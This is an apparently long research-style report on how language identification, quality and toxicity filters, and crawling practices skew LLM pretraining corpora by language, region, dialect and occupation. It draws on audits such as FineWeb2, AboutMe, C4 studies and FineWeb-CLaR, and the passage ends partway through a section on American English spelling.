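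The last column covers only genuine documents that GlotLID had labelled correctly, not those it missed. The word lists may also repeat its bias towards religious text, because Penedo and colleagues built them from GlotLID's training data. A contamination score below 10% doesn't guarantee a clean corpus, because a document needs only one distinctive word to pass.

Some of FineWeb2's published totals are hard to believe. It lists more Middle High German (3.4 gigabytes), which people stopped writing around 1500, than Swahili (3.1 gigabytes). Some of the German may come from digitised manuscripts, but most of it is more likely mislabelled. FineWeb2 also labels 21 million documents as Bosnian and 6 million as Croatian, although Croatia has more people than Bosnia. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are so similar that much of the text labelled Bosnian is probably Croatian or Serbian.

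In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) set out to better separate languages including Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. They added training data, merged some varieties that the identifier kept confusing, and created a label for noise. Combining several identifiers raised precision further but substantially reduced coverage of low-resource languages, so developers still have to choose between a small, mostly correct corpus and a larger, mostly mislabeled one.

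The leading laboratories may face a milder version of this choice. In the low-resource languages they had in common, Google's 2020 dataset was, after cleaning, about 20 times as large as CCNet, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, and about 180 times as large as OSCAR. Google had its own crawler and language identifiers, so the small amounts of text in open corpora may be a poor guide to how much Google could find.

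## How quality and toxicity filters remove some writers more than others

After sorting pages by language, developers filter out those that seem too low in quality or too offensive to train on. Some kinds of pages fail these filters much more often than others, and people in different places and jobs publish different kinds, so the filters can favor some writers without checking who wrote a page or where.

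### Three ways to reject a page

Some filters apply fixed rules about features such as length and repetition. One widely used set comes from Gopher, a language model DeepMind built in 2021, and RefinedWeb and FineWeb both drew on it. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied Gopher's rules to one page from each of 10.3 million websites that software had already labelled as English. The table lists some of the rules and how many pages failed each.

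| Gopher's rule | Pages failing |
|---|---|
| The page has between 50 and 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Repeated lines and phrases stay below set limits | 13.4% |
| The page contains at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | 9.7% |
| More than 80% of words contain a letter | 3.5% |
| Words average 3 to 10 characters | 0.9% |

Some pages failed several rules. Together, the rules removed about 28%.

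C4's word blocklist removed any page that contained even one listed word, so long pages were more likely to be removed. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 200-word page has a 98% chance of passing and a 5,000-word page has a 61% chance. C4's totals fit this pattern. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, C4 has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the blocklist, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The average removed document had about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the average document that stayed.

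To build a quality classifier, a developer collects reference text it considers good and a random sample of web pages, then trains software to tell the two apart by their words. The classifier then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the reference text. GPT-3's reference text was a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. A related method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and favours pages whose words the model can easily predict. Toxicity classifiers learn from examples of abusive and ordinary writing.

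### English rules in other languages

A well-written Swahili page contains none of Gopher's eight required words, so the rule would remove it. A Danish page might pass, but only because *to* and *have* are also Danish words. Translating the list is not enough, because German has several words for "the", including *der*, *die* and *das*, and Turkish expresses "to" and "of" with endings attached to other words. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues therefore made a new list for each language, using every word above a set frequency in reference text.

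Even counting words can be difficult in languages like Thai and Chinese, which don't put spaces between them. Software must first decide where each word ends, and its mistakes affect every rule about word length or repeated phrases. For languages without their own word-splitting software, the team used software made for the most closely related language that had it. Most earlier multilingual corpora had applied largely the same rules to every language.

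### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for websites with a page describing their owner, such as "about me" or "about us". They used software to identify each site's topic, whether an individual or an organisation ran it, and individuals' occupations from these descriptions. The software also assigned a country to 6.5 million of the sites, with about 91% accuracy. The team then tested ten filters (Gopher's rules, five quality models and four language identifiers) on another page from each site. For most of the nine that give scores, the team looked at which pages a developer would lose by removing the lowest-scoring 10%.

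Several filters removed pages from Asia at the highest rates. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an Eastern Asian page as a Northern European one, but it removed only 5.2% of all pages in this test. The test also required a CLD2 score of 0.99, while the Pile, an open corpus, required only 0.50. The fastText results are closer to real use, because the test's cutoff was 0.68 and FineWeb's is 0.65.

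Topic explains part of the difference. About 29% of Eastern Asian sites were in a group marked by words such as *quality* and *equipment*, probably mostly manufacturers, and pages in this group scored poorly wherever they came from. To separate the effects of topic and place, Lucy and colleagues ran a regression for each filter that also accounted for page length and whether the owner was an individual. The table shows the results in standard deviations of the filter's score, relative to a similar page from Africa. The figures for the United States and Britain are the sum of the regional effect and the effect of being in one of five core English-speaking countries.

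| Filter | Asia | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language identifiers* | | | |
| fastText | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| CLD2 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| CLD3 | −0.17 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| langdetect | −0.07 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| *Quality models, by reference text* | | | |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as in GPT-3) | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Reddit links | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
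| Wikipedia (classifier) | +0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Wikipedia (predictability) | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

Pages from Asia score lowest on all four language identifiers, even with topic held constant. Some of the paragraphs that lowered the scores were in English, but the software mislabelled them because they were full of product names, personal names or foreign place names. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its content in translation. A Hong Kong charity that publishes each notice in English and Chinese could have its English text filtered out this way.

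The quality models do not show the same pattern. On three of the five, African pages score slightly higher than American pages on the same topic. All the regional effects are small. By comparison, on the classifier modelled on GPT-3's, news sites score 0.41 standard deviations above art sites, and cleaning and repair services score 0.57 below art sites.

These results cover only pages that passed fastText's English test at 0.5, so they miss the English pages that language identification is worst at recognizing. They also exclude losses from earlier steps, which look much larger for Africa. About 224,000 (3.4%) of the 6.5 million sites with a known country were African, although the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Some of that shortfall is due to Africans publishing in French, Arabic or other languages.

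### Wealth, institutions and occupations

Lucy and colleagues found no convincing sign that a country's average score rises with its gross domestic product, as it should if filters favoured rich countries. Three filters showed a weak relationship, but it disappeared when the team left out China, which has a huge economy and is often the most heavily filtered country.

The test used total GDP, though, not GDP per person. India ranks far above Switzerland by that measure, so the result is weak evidence of whether filters favour places where people are better off. The team also left out countries with fewer than 500 sites, which are probably mostly small or poor.

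Gururangan and colleagues (2022) compared richer and poorer areas more directly by running a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on high school newspapers. According to Lucy and colleagues' summary, the filter was more likely to rate articles from wealthier, more educated and urban areas as high quality. School newspapers suit this test because their writers are of similar ages and write for similar readers, so a wealthy area can't score well simply because it has more law firms and fewer furniture shops. The articles may still differ in subject, and because wealth, education and city life tend to go together, the result doesn't establish which of them matters.

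Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters generally removed a larger share of organisations' pages than individuals', although they had expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Keeping only the tenth of pages with the highest fastText scores retained 8% of organisations' pages and 17% of individuals'. Part of the gap may arise because many organisations run online shops, whose pages are short and repetitive. But even within the same topic, individuals tended to score higher on eight of the nine scoring filters, all except the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites.

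Among individuals, scores differed greatly by occupation. The copy of GPT-3's classifier put 38% of pages by correspondents, including foreign correspondents, in its top tenth, and 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. Classifiers trained on links from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, and those trained on Wikipedia articles favoured research, film and music. The Wikipedia classifier also gave low scores to people who described themselves as *mama* or *mommy*. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score slightly higher on all five quality models, but prestige accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the variation between occupations.

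A quality classifier is thus partly a topic filter. This matters for poorly connected places because people there may publish on different topics from those that Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's users link to. If a plumber in Accra and a plumber in Ohio each explained how to repair a water tank, both pages would score low because of their topic. But there are many more pages about American water tanks, so removing the Ohio plumber's page would take less information out of the training data.

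### Blocklists and non-standard English

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's blocklist disproportionately removed text that discusses LGBTQ+ identities and text in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) call this variety African American Language. In *Data Caricatures*, they used software to count the documents written in it in C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the count by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, compared with an overall loss of 7.6%.

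The team then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as part of their reference text.

Both results depend on software that often mislabels text. For the test of 16 filters, Deas and colleagues chose documents that the software scored as at least 80% likely to be in African American Language. But when three native speakers checked documents from C4, they found features of African American Language in only 31% of those scored between 80% and 90%, and in 23% of those scored above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which are reasonable to filter out. The African American Language documents in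 the test were also about a third shorter on average, and short pages usually score lower on filters. The bias is plausible, but the test probably exaggerates it.

The team also tried the filters on text from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of African American speakers' conversations than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so easing the filters would mostly bring in other material, much of which may not come from native speakers. The annotators thought that 51% of the documents in the filtered C4 with features of African American English were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media.

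The blocklist removed many documents that the annotators considered stereotyping or inappropriate for a model to reproduce. They also considered about a quarter of the remaining documents stereotyping, though they rarely agreed on which ones.

There is much less evidence about varieties of English outside the United States. These figures may include some of those varieties, because one lyric that the software labelled as African American Language appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerians who write in Pidgin would face a similar problem if a classifier's reference text contained only standard English.

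### The people a removed text mentions

A filter can also change whom a corpus is about. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) matched people named in five samples of English pages from an August 2024 crawl to their entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted these people into men and women, and into Western and "post-colonial", which includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions removed by five of the seven filters they tested.

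| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

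C4's blocklist removed women almost twice as often as men, largely because it targets sexual words. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most. The blocklist removed post-colonial people less often than Westerners of the same sex. The quality classifiers removed far more text, and they removed men more often than women.

The filters did not change the overall balance much. Before any filtering, Western men accounted for two-thirds of all mentions and post-colonial women for 4.1%. C4's blocklist left the women's share at 4.1%, and the Reddit classifier raised it to 4.7%. These figures exclude people without a Wikidata entry. The blocklist's effect in C4 itself was larger, because C4's makers deleted the whole page, while this experiment removed only the sentence.

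*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters, two of which are word lists and two toxicity classifiers, along with three guardrails, which are programs that check what goes into or comes out of a finished chatbot. C4's blocklist flagged 61% of sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% for others, and 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans.

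These percentages are so high because the audit calculated them for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. They measure which groups C4's blocklist was most likely to flag within that set, not how likely an ordinary sentence about a Central American is to be removed. The 2% to 4% in the earlier study is a better guide to that likelihood, though it doesn't cover Central Americans separately.

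Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One flagged sentence came from a description of a film character, a Black drag queen who seemed to represent the activist Sylvia Rivera. The students often gave reasons for keeping a sentence, such as the practical information it contained or the political view it expressed.

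The error rate for filters in general is probably lower than nine in ten. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many hard cases, sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also judged sentences one at a time, with what removing them would lose in mind. A developer with trillions of tokens may accept many mistaken deletions to avoid a few dangerous pages, but that trade-off works only for groups with enough text to lose some.

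### Do filters make better models?

Developers filter web text because filtering raises benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained models on nine languages, from Swahili and Telugu to Russian and Chinese, and filtering improved the results in all nine. Raw web text is full of navigation menus and spam, so the gain is plausible. Swahili speakers also benefit from a better Swahili model.

But the tests measure reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense, not diversity, as Penedo and colleagues acknowledge. If a filter removes every page by home inspectors, or every page in Nigerian Pidgin, the scores may not fall. Deas and colleagues make the same point about African American Language, which is unlikely to appear in the benchmarks that guide filtering decisions. A higher score after filtering shows that the removed pages were less useful for the test on average, but not that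 every group of removed pages was less useful.

Stricter filtering can make models worse, even by the usual measures. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gao in which discarding too much text with the Pile's quality filter made models worse at some tasks. According to Stranisci and colleagues, a study led by Longpre found that removing toxic text made models less likely to produce unsafe output but lowered their benchmark scores.

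Quality classifiers are also poor at removing abuse, so a developer who wants to remove it needs a filter designed for that purpose. The Wikipedia classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested kept 85% of all sentences but around 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones. Both classifiers therefore increased the share of harmful sentences in the text.

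It is hard to know how far this applies to the leading laboratories. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that newer ones generally disclose less about filtering. They found no mention of filtering pretraining text for harm in the reports for DeepSeek-V3 and an early Claude model. In its Gemini report, Google said only that it removed harmful content according to its own policies.

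### Adapting filters to each language

The simplest fix is to keep the filtering rules but change their cutoffs for each language. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare several ways of adapting an English cutoff to another language, and ended up using three of them.

For Gopher's general quality rules, FineWeb2 sets each cutoff to remove the same share of a language's Wikipedia as the English cutoff removes from English Wikipedia. If 2% of English articles fail a rule, for example, the Thai cutoff is set so that 2% of Thai articles fail. For FineWeb's own rules, such as the one about punctuation at the ends of lines, FineWeb2 sets the cutoff to remove the most extreme 10% of the language's Wikipedia. For repetition, it uses ordinary web text and measures distance from the mean. If the English cutoff is two standard deviations above the English mean, the Thai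 cutoff is two standard deviations above the Thai mean.

Models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, including some the team had not used to design the filters. The comparison reflects everything that went into the corpus, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the filter cutoffs. In some languages, models trained on a corpus that specialists had built by hand outperformed those trained on FineWeb2.

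Relying on Wikipedia makes encyclopedia articles the standard for normal writing. The cutoffs will also be odd for a language whose Wikipedia consists mostly of two-line articles about villages. For languages without a Wikipedia, the team used its language identifier's training text, which is mostly religious for many small languages.

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, dropped fixed cutoffs altogether and looked for pages that are unusual for their language. Their software measures eight features of each page:

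- its number of words
- how much it repeats characters
- how much it repeats words
- its share of special characters, including emojis
- its share of common words
- its share of offensive words
- its language-identification score
- how easily a model trained on Wikipedia can predict it

It then builds many random decision trees, which keep splitting the pages into smaller groups until each page is alone. An unusual page takes fewer splits to isolate. With *h* as the average number of splits a page needs and *c* as the number expected for a typical page, its anomaly score is

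2^(−*h*/*c*).

A typical page scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many splits scores 0.71. The software removes pages that score too high. This removed about 7.7% of documents, even though much of the text came from corpora that other teams had already cleaned.

The team tested the method by further training three existing models on text cleaned in different ways. The method raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 20 points over unfiltered text and 3 to 10 points over fixed cutoffs. In Swahili, the smallest model's score rose from 0.08 with unfiltered text to 0.29 with the method, and the largest model's rose from 0.35 to 0.44.

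Shen and colleagues also compared their finished corpus, DCAD-2000, with FineWeb2 on a test of sorting text by topic. With the largest model, accuracy rose from 17.2% with FineWeb2 to 26.4% with DCAD-2000 in the languages with the least text, and from 41.7% to 47.9% in those with the most. Better filtering can't account for the whole gain, because DCAD-2000 combines FineWeb2 with newer crawls and another multilingual corpus.

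The method treats the majority of a language's pages as the standard. In a corpus that is mostly scripture, a teenager's blog full of slang and emojis would differ from the other pages on several of the eight features, so the software could delete the rare first-hand writing and keep the scripture. The team reports how many documents it removed in each language and how the models scored, but not what kinds of writers had produced the removed documents.

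## What audits of finished corpora show

Researchers can measure the combined effect of all these steps by working out where the text in a finished corpus came from. Few web pages record where their author lives, so auditors rely on indirect clues, and different clues can place the same page in different countries. Auditors can examine only Common Crawl and open corpora, not the leading laboratories' own corpora.

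### Five kinds of clue

Suppose a columnist in Nairobi blogs about a visit to London, using a .com address and a rented server in Virginia. An auditor who looked up server locations would count the post as American, and one who relied on country-code domains would leave it out. An auditor who read the blog's "about me" page would count it as Kenyan, and one who searched the text for place names would count it as British.

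Auditors find a server's location from its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. This works for almost any page that is still online, but it measures where hosting companies keep their machines. Writers in countries with few data centres often rent space abroad. Large sites keep copies on several continents, so the location an auditor finds can also depend on where they connect from.

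A country-code domain is better evidence of a tie to a place, but most sites don't have one. In Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl, 43.5% of pages had .com addresses. Some countries and territories also sell their domains worldwide. The .io domain, popular with technology companies, belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory, which has no permanent residents. The crawl included 7.7 million .io pages, more than the 6.3 million under South Africa's .za. Tuvalu's .tv had 5.2 million.

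Other parts of an address, such as a folder named /uk/ or a setting like *country=ca*, can help locate pages on .com sites. These clues usually identify a site's intended readers, so a company's pages for Kenyan readers may come from an office in London.

AboutMe, a study of quality filters, used the self-descriptions on websites' "about" pages, which come closest to identifying authors. This method works only for sites that have such a page and name a place on it. The places mentioned in a text show whom it is about rather than who wrote it.

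### Where the servers are

Early audits relied on server locations. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* checked where 175,000 randomly chosen pages from C4 were hosted and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States. Among other countries with large English-speaking populations, India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. India therefore had about 1.7% of the whole sample and Nigeria about 0.015%, or some 27 pages.

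Nigerians almost certainly wrote more of C4 than the share hosted in Nigeria. Many Nigerian sites presumably use foreign servers. In the March 2025 crawl, Nigeria's .ng domain alone held 0.06% of pages, four times the share of C4 hosted in Nigeria, even though that crawl included every language and C4 is limited to English.

Hosting location can also mislead auditors about C4's largest single website, Google's patent search, which includes foreign patents machine-translated into English. About 5% of the patents in C4 came from Japan's patent office and 2.5% from China's, but an auditor going by hosting location would assign them to wherever Google's servers are.

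*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 100,000 addresses from each of five corpora, including C4. Most pages in each corpus came from American servers, and most of the rest from other English-speaking countries. The developers of all five set out to collect English text, so the result is weak evidence about the web in general. Between 60.1% and 77.5% of the documents in each corpus had .com addresses, so country-code domains could have been used to locate less than half of any corpus.

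### Web text, tweets and population

*Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) compares the amount of text from each country with its population. The web data are 16.65 billion words from 166 countries, taken from Common Crawl pages from 2014 to 2017 on country-code domains, excluding endings such as .io and .tv. The Twitter data are 4.14 billion words of tweets sent from within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities. The table shows some of the regions, with Africa's three subregions combined.

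| Region | People | Web words | Words in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 14.5% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| United States and Canada | 4.8% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Africa's share of the web words was about a quarter of its share of the population, and South Asia's was about an eighth. The United States and Canada were almost as underrepresented as Africa, which cannot reflect how much their people write. The table partly measures which domains people prefer, because most American sites use .com, while Eastern European sites tend to use their national domains.

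Dunn and Adams found a correlation of 0.39 between a country's web text and its population, where 1 means that text rises exactly in line with population and 0 means no linear relationship. Adjusting population for internet access raised the correlation to 0.49. Squaring these figures shows that population alone accounts for 15% of the variation between countries and access-adjusted population for 24%, which leaves most of it unexplained. The access statistics dated from 2011, several years before much of the text, which may have weakened the relationship.

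Web text and tweets were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Africa's share of the tweets was nearly three times its share of the web text, which fits the idea that many people write in apps but do not have websites. However, Dunn and Adams could not tell whether residents or visitors had sent the African tweets, and collecting them around cities favoured richer people.

### How much access explains in Africa

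Common Crawl publishes more recent figures by continent, also based on country-code domains. The table covers its crawls from January to March 2026. The last column leaves out pages that Common Crawl could not assign to a continent.

| Continent | Share of all pages | Share of assignable pages |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 29.70% | 65.6% |
| Asia | 8.89% | 19.7% |
| South America | 2.97% | 6.6% |
| North America | 1.59% | 3.5% |
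| Oceania | 1.48% | 3.3% |
| Africa | 0.61% | 1.35% |
| Not assignable (.com, .org and others) | 54.77% | – |

Africa accounts for 0.61% of all pages, and 1.35% of the 45.24% whose continent is known. It has about 19% of the world's people, so its representation ratio (share of pages with a known continent divided by share of population) is 0.07.

Measuring how much of this shortfall comes from people being offline requires a figure for Africa's share of internet users that covers the same countries. The ITU's figure of 42% online excludes Egypt, Algeria, Morocco and other Arab states, where roughly a fifth of Africans live. If 42% of people in those states were online too, Africa would have 10.5% of the world's internet users (19% × 42 ÷ 76). If everyone in those states were online, it would have 13.4%. Internet use in the larger of these states is well above 42%, so the true share must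 lie between these two figures, and 12% is a reasonable estimate.

Unequal access therefore lowers Africa's expected share of text from 19% to about 12%, a factor of 1.6. The remaining drop, from 12% to 1.35%, is a factor of about nine, or roughly eight to ten across the range. On these figures, whether people are online explains much less of the shortfall than what happens once they are online.

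The factor of nine is probably too high, because many African sites use .com. But Africa's share of all pages would reach 12%, its share of internet users, only if about 21% of the unassignable pages were African. If only 3.4% were African, as among the sites in the AboutMe study, Africa would have about 2.5% of all pages, roughly a fifth of its share of users. This estimate is rough because the study counted sites rather than pages and covered only English.

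Other errors make Africa's share look too large. For years, anyone could register a free address under the domains of Mali (.ml), Gabon (.ga) or the Central African Republic (.cf), so some of the 0.61% is not African. The figures also describe the crawl before language identification and filtering, which may remove African pages more often than others.

The calculation also treats all internet users alike. Some of the remaining gap must come from shared phones and poor connections, so better access could still narrow it.

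The African pages are also spread unevenly across countries. South Africa has about 4% of the continent's people, but its domain held 0.23% of all pages in the March 2025 crawl, which is more than a third of Africa's average share that year (0.63%). Nigeria's domain had 1.59 million pages and Iceland's had 1.55 million, though Nigeria has roughly 600 times as many people.

Africa's position has improved slowly. Its share of all pages doubled from 0.30% in 2017 to 0.61% in early 2026, but country-code domains from every other continent also grew relative to .com. Among pages that can be assigned to a continent, Africa's share rose only from 1.0% to 1.35%.

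### Locating 30.9 billion documents

In *FineWeb-CLaR* (September 2026), Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues tried to assign a country to every document in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They first sampled Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026 and built a table of 1.3 million websites and website sections. Each record counted as a vote for a country, with more weight if the domain agreed with the language settings in the page's code. They rated an entry "high" confidence if one country had at least 20 weighted votes, made up at least 90% of the total, and appeared in three or more crawls.

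The team then checked each document's address against the table. If the address had no match, they looked in it for clues such as /jp/, and if that failed, they used the country-code domain, ignoring widely sold endings such as .io. They did not read the documents.

This method assigned a country to 7.9 billion of the 30.9 billion documents, or 25.6%. Al Ghussin and colleagues also report totals for an earlier version that included only a small sample of the English text. The difference between the two versions implies that the method located about 19% of English documents but more than half of those in other languages. A Kenyan who blogs in English at a .com address is therefore likely to be missing from the count.

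The largest group was English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents, or one in six of those matched to a country. Americans have surely written more of FineWeb than Britons have, but much of their writing is on .com sites, whose addresses don't identify a country. Comparisons are more reliable between countries whose people use their national domains about equally often.

The team checked the labels on samples of 1,000 addresses at each confidence level against the server's location and the country declared in the page's code.

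| Confidence in the label | Matches server | Matches declared country | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21.9% | 41.4% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 19.8% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Low | 17.1% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| Address clue or domain only | 37.8% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

Even high-confidence labels, which cover 30% of the located documents, matched the declared country less than half the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues argue that the three signals measure different things, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a label is wrong. That is fair, particularly since website software often fills in a default country. But the test provides little evidence that the labels identify where authors live, and the team warns against using them that way.

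Errors of this kind are unlikely to explain all of the differences between regions, which exceed a hundredfold. Oceania has 719 million English documents, while Middle Africa, which includes Angola, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has 20.5 million despite having more than four times as many people. Part of the gap is due to language, since few people in Middle Africa write mainly in English.

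### Gaps that disappeared

In the version that kept only about one-fiftieth of FineWeb's English, several regions seemed to lack text on some cultural subjects, and the Caribbean seemed to lack it on all 14 that the team studied. These gaps came from auditing a sample, because when the team used all of the English text, each of the 266 combinations of region and subject had at least 50 documents.

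Fifty documents is a very low threshold for a region with tens of millions of documents, and it is unclear who wrote the text that filled the gaps. The Caribbean has 66.5 million English documents and only 3.6 million in its countries' other main languages, although most people there speak Spanish, French or Haitian Creole. Middle Africa, where schools usually teach in French or Portuguese, has 20.5 million English documents and 1.6 million in its countries' other main languages. Some of the English probably comes from hotels, international organisations and local people writing for readers abroad, and some may have no connection with the region. The excluded domain endings that Al Ghussin and colleagues name include Cameroon's .cm but not Gabon's .ga or the Central African Republic's .cf, both of which foreigners could register for free.

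Real gaps remain between locales, which are pairings of a language and a country. Chichewa is the most widely spoken language in Malawi, but the audit located 546 Chichewa documents there, compared with about 2.4 million times as many in British English. More Chichewa may be among the three-quarters of documents without a country. Some locales have even fewer documents than Chichewa in Malawi. The audit analysed subjects only in locales with at least 500 usable documents, which left 5,954 locales.

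Many of those locales depend on very few publishers. The median locale draws on 116 websites, but 34% of locales get more than half of their documents from a single site. In 83 locales, every document comes from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. Thousands of documents in a language from one country may therefore all come from one company.

Documents in the same language can also cover a different mix of subjects in different countries. Al Ghussin and colleagues measured the difference on a scale from 0, for an identical mix, to 1, for no overlap. English from India and English from the United States were 0.071 apart, and Arabic from Egypt and Arabic from Morocco were 0.079 apart. Random halves of a single locale's documents were rarely more than 0.002 apart.

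The audit does not reliably show which subjects Indians write about more than Americans do, because the software's choice of subject matched the one that two human annotators agreed on in only 22.4% of cases. The differences are probably real, since simulated labelling errors at that rate did not make them disappear.

### Languages and their speakers

Measuring by language avoids the problem of .com addresses, because software can identify a page's language regardless of its domain or server location. The table shows each language's official 2022 share of Common Crawl divided by OBDILCI's 2025 estimates of its share of speakers and of internet users.

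| Language | Share of pages | Pages ÷ speakers | Pages ÷ internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.6% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Japanese | 4.7% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 4.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Japanese is at least as well represented as English, so the skew is not only towards English. Chinese is poorly represented by both measures, and a lack of access cannot be the reason, because Chinese speakers are more likely than average to be online. More likely causes are closed apps and a crawler that runs in a Virginia data centre and requests pages in English.

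Languages of poorer countries can do even worse. In the web text that Dunn and Adams collected, Icelandic supplied 0.8% of the words and ranked 19th. Hindi did not make the top 20, although it has hundreds of millions of speakers and Icelandic has fewer than 400,000. The corpus leaves out .com sites, which exaggerates the contrast, and many Indians publish in English. Even so, Hindi's share was far below the 3.8% of web content that OBDILCI's model estimates, which suggests that the model may overstate Hindi's presence.

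The table also groups text by Americans, Indians and Nigerians in a single English row, although evidence from servers and addresses suggests they wrote very unequal shares of it.

### Countries named in image captions

Audits of place names avoid some of these problems, but they measure whom a text is about rather than who wrote it. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (October 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei examined five large collections of captioned images that developers use to train and test models. Their software searched the captions and related text for 3,413 names of countries, nationalities and cities. A country's name earned it four points, a nationality three and a city two. They assigned each record to the country with the most points, leaving out ties and records that named no place.

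The United States came first in four of the five collections, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the records that had a country. Europe, North America and Oceania together accounted for 61% to 77%. In the fifth collection, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated websites or similar captions might be responsible. Alternatively, their list may include German country names, in which case the software may have counted English captions about islands, because *Island* is German for Iceland. However, that mistake would probably have raised Iceland's share in the other collections too.

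A country's share of the captions correlated strongly with its share of world GDP (0.78 on average). GDP share predicted caption share better than population, internet use, income per person or tourist arrivals did. Large economies produce more news, products and events to photograph, and probably have more photographers, but the audit cannot separate these causes.

Nayeem and Rafiei also compared English captions from Wikipedia with a sample in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The American share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in the other languages, but the world's ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the non-English records. The comparison included no language spoken mainly in South Asia or Africa, so captions in Hindi or Swahili might have produced a different result.

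## Whether the skew reaches what models know and say

An unequal corpus could still produce a fairly equal model. A few pages may be enough to teach a model a fact, and it may be able to use what it learned in English when it answers in Hausa. Most research compares existing models with existing corpora, which can show that both are skewed in the same direction, but not that the skew in the corpora caused the skew in the models. A few researchers have tested for causation by training models on corpora that differ in only one respect.

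### American English from corpus to chatbot

Spelling makes the bias toward American English unusually easy to trace through the stages of building a model. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as *color* and *colour* or *apartment* and *flat*. For each pair, they calculated how often the American form was used as a share of both forms in six corpora. They also wrote a program, DiAlign, that compares how often a text's two- to five-word phrases appear in American and British books. It correctly labelled 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC as American or British.

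| Corpus | American share, spelling pairs | American share, vocabulary pairs | Documents DiAlign classed as American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

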